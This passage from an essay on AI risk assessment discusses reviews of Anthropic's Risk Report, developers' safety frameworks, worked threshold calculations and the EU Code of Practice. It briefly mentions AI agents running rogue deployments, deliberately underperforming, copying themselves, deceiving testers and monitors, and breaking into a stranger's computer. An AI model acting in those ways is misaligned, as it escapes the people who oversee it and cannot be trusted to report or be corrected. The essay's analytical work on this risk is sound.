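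Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, though it made no redactions. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had much better access when it wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk in July had been low, but thought that Anthropic's models might already have passed the company's early warning point, which is when automation doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic had concluded that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace.

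METR also has to decide what to leave out of its own work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The main threat was "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run without the developer's knowledge or permission. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), an automated summary of the report, METR found that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but couldn't make it highly robust.

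The same summary notes that METR excluded indirect undermining of human control. Several of Anthropic's eight pathways, such as poor work on safety research and bad influence on government decisions, seem to belong at least partly to that category. METR's finding about rogue deployment therefore provides little evidence about those pathways and is not a second opinion on Anthropic's whole list.

### Other developers' lists

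Other developers also build their frameworks around a few named categories, but choose different ones. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covered cyberattacks, several kinds of weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and the automation of AI research, and took a more exploratory approach to misalignment. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025, covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. All three included cyberattacks, which Anthropic's Risk Report leaves out.

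In 2025, OpenAI's framework had a second tier of "research categories" for threats that might become serious but didn't yet meet its conditions for tracking. These included AI systems that deliberately underperform, copy themselves or undermine safeguards. This is a sensible way to handle known gaps, because it records a threat before anyone can estimate it. But one condition for tracking was that OpenAI could measure the risk. That is reasonable for a company that needs to know when to act, but it meant a threat could stay off the main list because it was hard to measure rather than unlikely.

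Google DeepMind identified the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then worked out which abilities each would require. This method leaves out harms that can't be foreseen. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list in 2025, so the earlier list was missing something the company came to consider important.

None of these frameworks gave a probability for harm outside its categories. Anthropic went further in August 2026 by naming that part of the risk and arguing that it was low. The argument is weak, but the other developers offered none for readers to criticise.

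### Ratings in words

Anthropic doesn't define how likely "very low" or "low" is. Its change to the misalignment rating could mean that the estimated risk rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000, or from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100. Readers also can't use the ratings to calculate whether eight pathways with a "very low" risk have a total risk that is still very low.

No one can score a risk rating such as "low" the way they would score a forecaster's probabilities, because people can always say afterwards that "low" meant whatever fits the outcome.

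The wording of a threat description also makes it harder to notice when a conclusion about risk depends on a definition. Between February and August, Anthropic changed its description of the threat from new biological and chemical weapons. The old version covered AI that can "significantly help" attackers, and the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant help but don't meet the new description. Mowshowitz thinks replacing experts is a reasonable main scenario, but he worries about ignoring other routes.

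In the same chapter, Anthropic does give estimates, quoted by Mowshowitz, for the development of a weapon much worse than COVID-19. Each potential attacker has a 1–10% chance of trying, an attempt has a 1–10% chance of success, and a successful attacker has a 5–20% chance per decade of releasing the weapon, deliberately or by accident. These multiply to between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each attacker. With ten attackers, the range is about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the lowest and highest totals Mowshowitz quotes.

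The estimate is imprecise, since its highest figure is 400 times its lowest. But readers can challenge each step. Mowshowitz, for example, argues that the estimated chances of an attempt and of a release are both too low, particularly for accidents. Readers have no steps to challenge in "low, but not negligible", his summary of Anthropic's overall view of biological risk.

Even numbers like these are almost impossible to score, because a decade without a catastrophe is very likely at either end of the range. Readers could more easily hold developers to forecasts about smaller events. When Anthropic said that the classifier gap made other unknown problems more likely, it could have given a probability that it would find another safeguard not working before its next report. After several reports, readers would know whether to trust those probabilities.

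## Making decisions when the outside risk cannot be estimated

A developer has to decide whether to release an AI model even if nobody can say how likely the risk assessment is to be wrong. Some researchers would publish risk numbers anyway and improve them over time, and some would report ranges. Others would keep such probabilities out of government policy, or rely on protection that works whatever the threat turns out to be. The best choice depends largely on how often events test the risk model and how much doubt is acceptable for the decision.

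### How much doubt one decision can absorb

Suppose a regulator forbids the release of any AI model with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. A developer calculates a chance of 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the limit. Let d be the probability that the developer's risk model is wrong, and r the chance of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is then

(1 − d) × 0.00001 + d × r

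and it exceeds the limit when d is greater than

(0.0001 − 0.00001) ÷ (r − 0.00001)

| Doubt about the risk model (d) | Total if r is 0.1% | Total if r is 1% | Total if r is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1 in 95,000 | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 17,000 |
| 0.5% | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 2,000 (over the limit) |
| 5% | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 2,000 (over) | 1 in 200 (over) |
| 20% | 1 in 4,800 (over) | 1 in 500 (over) | 1 in 50 (over) |
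| Doubt at which the answer flips | 9.1% | 0.9% | 0.09% |

If r is 1%, the regulator should approve the release only if it is more than 99% sure of the risk model. Few AI risk models justify that much confidence. If r is 0.01% or less, the regulator should approve the release however much it doubts the risk model, because the total risk stays within the limit even if the model is worthless.

If r is 1%, cutting the developer's own estimate to zero would only raise the flipping point from 0.9% to 1%. The decision depends almost entirely on d and r, and the developer can't get either from its risk model.

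### How often events test a risk model

Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, distinguish two kinds of forecasting. In "weather-like" tasks, forecasters soon find out whether they were right and then try again, so they learn how far to trust their model. In "climate-like" tasks, the outcome comes too late for the decision, or there are too few outcomes to learn from. Thompson, in *Evaluating climate-like models*, gives two reasons why climate-like tasks are difficult. People want predictions over longer periods than their records cover, and conditions may change so much that old data no longer apply. Both are true of advanced AI. Smith (2014), in *Clarity before Consensus*, also counts reactor safety and national intelligence as climate-like.

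Thompson and Smith call an event that a model can't produce a "Big Surprise". In weather-like tasks, modellers can address this problem by continuing to test the model on new cases. In climate-like tasks, experts have to judge how far the model may be from reality and publish that judgement with the forecast, as the IPCC did with its 2013 temperature projections.

Adding detail to the model instead can make forecasts worse. In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, a model whose equations are only slightly wrong can produce very wrong probabilities, even from perfect starting data. Thompson and Smith call this the Hawkmoth Effect. The mathematical result doesn't carry over to most AI risk models, because a formula that multiplies a few factors isn't chaotic. But adding detail to these models may still not reveal what they leave out. For example, SaferAI could refine its ten ransomware factors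 for years without learning whether successful attacks attract new criminals.

Cyber estimates are the easiest AI risk estimates to check against outcomes, because criminals attack firms every day and surveys record the losses. Murray and colleagues point out that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, analysts can easily review what went wrong. But there is little data on how much of the damage is due to AI, and worms that cause $10 billion of damage are too rare for estimates of their risk to be checked this way.

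Biological estimates are in between. Researchers can test individual steps, such as whether AI helps novices in a laboratory, and repeat the test with newer AI systems, but they can't test attacks this way. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of recent biological attacks puts an upper limit on the risk, but this limit is loose. By the rule of three, 50 years without a large deliberate epidemic would be compatible with an annual risk of up to 6%. That is four times the 1.5% that experts gave for a world in which AI matches top virologists.

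Of the AI risk estimates, those for losing control of AI are the most like climate estimates. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, argues that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction. But that figure would describe current AI, not the future systems that people worry about. Smaller incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into a stranger's computer, can test parts of the argument about losing control, but they provide much less evidence about whether people could stop a far more capable system.

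### Publishing numbers so that others can correct them

SaferAI publishes estimates now and expects to revise them. Murray and colleagues argue that a number is easier to prove wrong than a phrase such as "significantly increases the risk", and that it helps people find exactly where they disagree. Critics could find many of the faults in the first full nuclear risk study because the analysts had written down their assumptions.

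With numbers, a company or regulator can also set a limit in advance. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call this limit a risk threshold, the greatest likelihood and severity of harm that the company or regulator will accept. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should happen at most once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

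AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead of risk thresholds. A capability threshold requires extra protection once a model can do something dangerous. These thresholds are easier to test, but a company that sets them without estimating risk may accept far more danger from one threat than from another. A risk threshold can use the same unit, such as expected deaths, for every threat. Setting it in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

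The main objection is that AI risk estimates are too unreliable to support a strict limit. A limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, which is easy when the risk is uncertain. In the worked example, if d is 5% and r is 10%, the developer is within the limit by its own calculation but 50 times over it in total.

Koessler and colleagues accept much of this objection and recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. A company would use its risk threshold to help choose capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those. Exceeding the risk threshold might require the company to tell its board or regulator, or to run more tests, without automatically blocking the release. A company could make low estimates harder to engineer by having different outside experts estimate different steps of an attack.

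This is a sensible compromise, but it doesn't remove the doubt about the risk model. A company that uses a faulty risk model to choose its capability thresholds will put them in the wrong place, and an AI model that stays below them will seem safer than it is. Publishing numbers helps most with cyber estimates, because new data on losses can expose mistakes. For loss of control, critics can examine the reasoning, but they rarely have outcomes to compare the estimates with.

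Even with better estimates, someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. They think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set the limit on AI risk, because the public bears much of that risk.

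### Ranges instead of single figures

A developer who can't defend a single figure could report a range for the risk, such as 0.1% to 5%. This is the idea behind imprecise probability, which uses a set of probabilities to represent someone's uncertainty. On a common version, one option is clearly better than another only if it does better under every probability in the set.

Suppose an incident with that range of probabilities would cost $1 billion. The expected loss is between $1 million and $50 million. The developer considers two measures, each on its own:

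| Measure | Cost | Expected saving | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring that halves the chance of the incident | $200,000 | $500,000 to $25 million | Yes, anywhere in the range |
| A delay that removes the danger completely | $10 million | $1 million to $50 million | Only if the probability is above 1% |

The range is enough to decide on monitoring but not on the delay. A single estimate of 2% would have favoured both measures and hidden the fact that the case for the delay depended on a guess. The range also shows that further research needs only to give the developer good evidence of whether the probability is above or below 1%, rather than an exact figure.

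The same method works for the threshold example. Someone who thinks r could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10% can still approve the release if d is 0.05% and refuse it if d is 20%. If d is 0.5% or 5%, they can't decide from the range alone. Wisakanto and colleagues use a simpler version, with bands of likelihood that span orders of magnitude.

A range needs as much justification as a single number, and experts can leave the same scenario out of both. An honest range for loss of control might be so wide that it decides very few cases. One way to decide the remaining cases is to use the worst probability in the range, which here would favour the delay. But the decision then depends on the most extreme estimate, so anyone who can widen the range can change the outcome. The rule is easier to defend when the harm would be irreversible and the delay could be reversed.

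Using a range of probabilities can also lead people to turn down a guaranteed gain. Suppose someone thinks the probability of an event is between 10% and 80%. They may refuse a bet that wins $15 if the event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does, because at 80% the bet loses money on average. They may also refuse a second bet that wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't, because at 10% that one loses money on average. But taking both bets would guarantee them $5.

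The usual reply is that people should judge the two bets together, because the pair is worth $5 at every probability in the range. Similarly, if one safety measure is worthwhile only when the risk is high and another only when it is low, a government that considers them separately may reject both, even though it would gain from adopting them together.

### Keeping the probabilities out of policy

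In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a reliable theory or a good forecasting record. Astronomers, for example, can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact using well-tested physics and data from thousands of smaller impacts. Narayanan and Kapoor find nothing comparable for AI.

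They also argue that a good record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks, because someone who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million can still keep an excellent record. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never gives a probability below 1%. The other is more accurate, but showing this with 95% confidence would take about 100 million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

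Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is partly about democracy. They think a government shouldn't limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They don't object to companies using risk forecasts, or to forecasts of AI's test scores and economic effects. They also doubt that people can communicate much with the risk numbers. For example, Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, roughly a thousand times higher than what Narayanan and Kapoor would consider optimistic.

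Thompson and Smith provide some support for ignoring a forecast that contains little information. They worked with a network of aid organisations that has 72 hours after an alert to decide whether to release money and how to spend it. Forecasts of heatwaves in Pakistan were good enough to act on several days ahead. For some other hazards, Thompson and Smith expected forecasts to be nearly useless, and planned to advise the organisations to decide on other grounds. Using a poor forecast because it is the best available can waste the organisations' limited time.

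A reader objected in a comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that an uncertain risk could be high as well as low. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but a good policy should also be adequate if the risk is high. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a judgement about probability that they don't justify in the essay. A government that doesn't use risk estimates still has to decide how much to do, and doing very little makes sense only if the risk is small.

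Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply is that people who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof. This is a political principle and provides no evidence that the risk is low. The principle is reasonable for costly measures that a government could adopt later without much loss, but less so if waiting might make the harm irreversible. Their case is also much stronger for extinction than for ransomware, where analysts can check estimates against yearly losses.

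Another reader of the essay pointed out that a policymaker needs to know how much a measure would reduce the risk, which a p(doom) doesn't provide. If everyone expects engineers to deflect a large asteroid, the estimated chance of an impact is close to zero, but someone still has to deflect it. A p(doom) may likewise be low because people expect governments and companies to work hard on safety, in which case it is no argument against that work.

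More recently, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, emphasised resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They consider it the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they favour a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one.

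A government can justify some spending on resilience without estimating AI risk, but it can't set the whole budget that way. Suppose a system for detecting epidemics early costs $50 million a year and prevents $200 million a year of expected damage from natural epidemics. The government should build it even if AI adds no risk. But if expanding the system would cost another $100 million a year and prevent only $60 million more of the expected damage from natural epidemics, the case for expanding it depends on how much risk AI adds.

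### Margins and layers that work against unnamed threats

Engineers often respond to risks they can't estimate by adding protection. An AI developer can restrict what a model can access, release it to a few users first, and make sure staff can shut it down. These measures don't depend on knowing why a model might misbehave. For example, a cap on how many computing jobs an AI agent can delete would have limited the damage in Anthropic's accident, whether the cause was a mistake or sabotage.

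In the threshold example with r at 1%, suppose the developer adds a layer of protection that stops 90% of catastrophes, including those its risk model leaves out. The answer then changes at a doubt of 9.9% instead of 0.9%. Reducing only the calculated risk tenfold would raise that point to just 0.99%.

The layer has this effect only if it is independent of the risk model. Suppose that if the risk model is wrong, there is a 20% chance that the same mistake also defeats the layer, perhaps because an AI that deceived its testers can deceive its monitors too. The answer then flips at about 3.5%. That is still nearly four times the original 0.9%, so even a partly independent layer helps considerably.

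A safety margin on the calculated risk gives less protection against a faulty risk model. If the regulator required the calculated risk to be at most a tenth of the limit, the developer in the example would already comply and would be no better protected. NASA's practice of reserving part of its risk allowance for missed threats has the same weakness when the calculated risk is very small.

A margin can be more useful if it applies to capabilities. If a developer thinks its tests may miss some of a model's abilities, it can add safeguards well before the model reaches the dangerous level. A regulator could also reserve part of an overall risk limit for unnamed threats. Koessler and colleagues report that American regulators once limited the risk from each of three rocket launch hazards to 30 in a million, then replaced these limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million. The combined limit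 was ten in a million higher than the sum of the old ones, apparently because of rounding. An AI regulator could deliberately leave a larger gap, though nobody could prove it was large enough.

Koessler and colleagues recommend larger margins for harms that are more serious and harder to reverse. The Dutch nuclear industry's threshold becomes 100 times stricter with each tenfold increase in deaths. The maximum annual probability is 1 in 100,000 for ten deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in 1 billion for 1,000 deaths.

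Every extra layer of protection costs money or delays a useful product, and without a probability nobody can say how much protection is enough. British safety law offers a partial answer, which is to reduce a risk until the burden of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit. Critics call this rule vague and say it can discourage innovation. It also requires some estimate of what each measure achieves, but a rough one is often enough, because the rule rejects only measures whose burden far outweighs their benefit.

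People can also test a layer of protection more easily than a forecast of catastrophe. For example, staff can practise shutting down a misbehaving agent, measure how long it takes and repeat the drill the next month. The drill can't show how a much more capable AI system would respond, but it can reveal that the shutdown procedure doesn't work.

### What European rules require

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act, draws on several of these approaches. Its safety rules, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, apply to the most advanced models. A company that signs them must identify the large-scale risks from its model, analyse each one and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add protection and assess the risks again. It must complete this process before it puts the model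 on the market.

The Code requires every signatory to assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks. They develop scenarios for each risk and estimate its probability and severity, but they may express the estimate in words, such as "moderate".

AI companies must decide in advance which levels of risk they will accept. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these levels must be measurable and based on what a model can do, but each company chooses how much risk to tolerate.

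The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes these levels as having built-in safety margins. Under the Code, the margin should allow for a model that improves after the assessment, tests that miss some of its abilities, and safeguards that fail. These are important ways a risk model can be wrong, but the Code doesn't specify the margin's size. For risks that scientists can't yet fully assess, the European Commission's text invokes the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to ignore a serious danger.

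The Code therefore sets no maximum probability of catastrophe. The AI Act does set a threshold for computing power, and presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that its rules would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years.

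Under these rules, a developer that calculates a risk of 1 in 100,000 could choose a limit of 1 in 10,000 and argue that a tenfold margin is adequate. The Code doesn't require the developer to report how much doubt about its risk model would reverse the decision. A regulator could ask for that figure and the value of r behind it, then judge whether the developer's evidence justifies so much confidence in the model.
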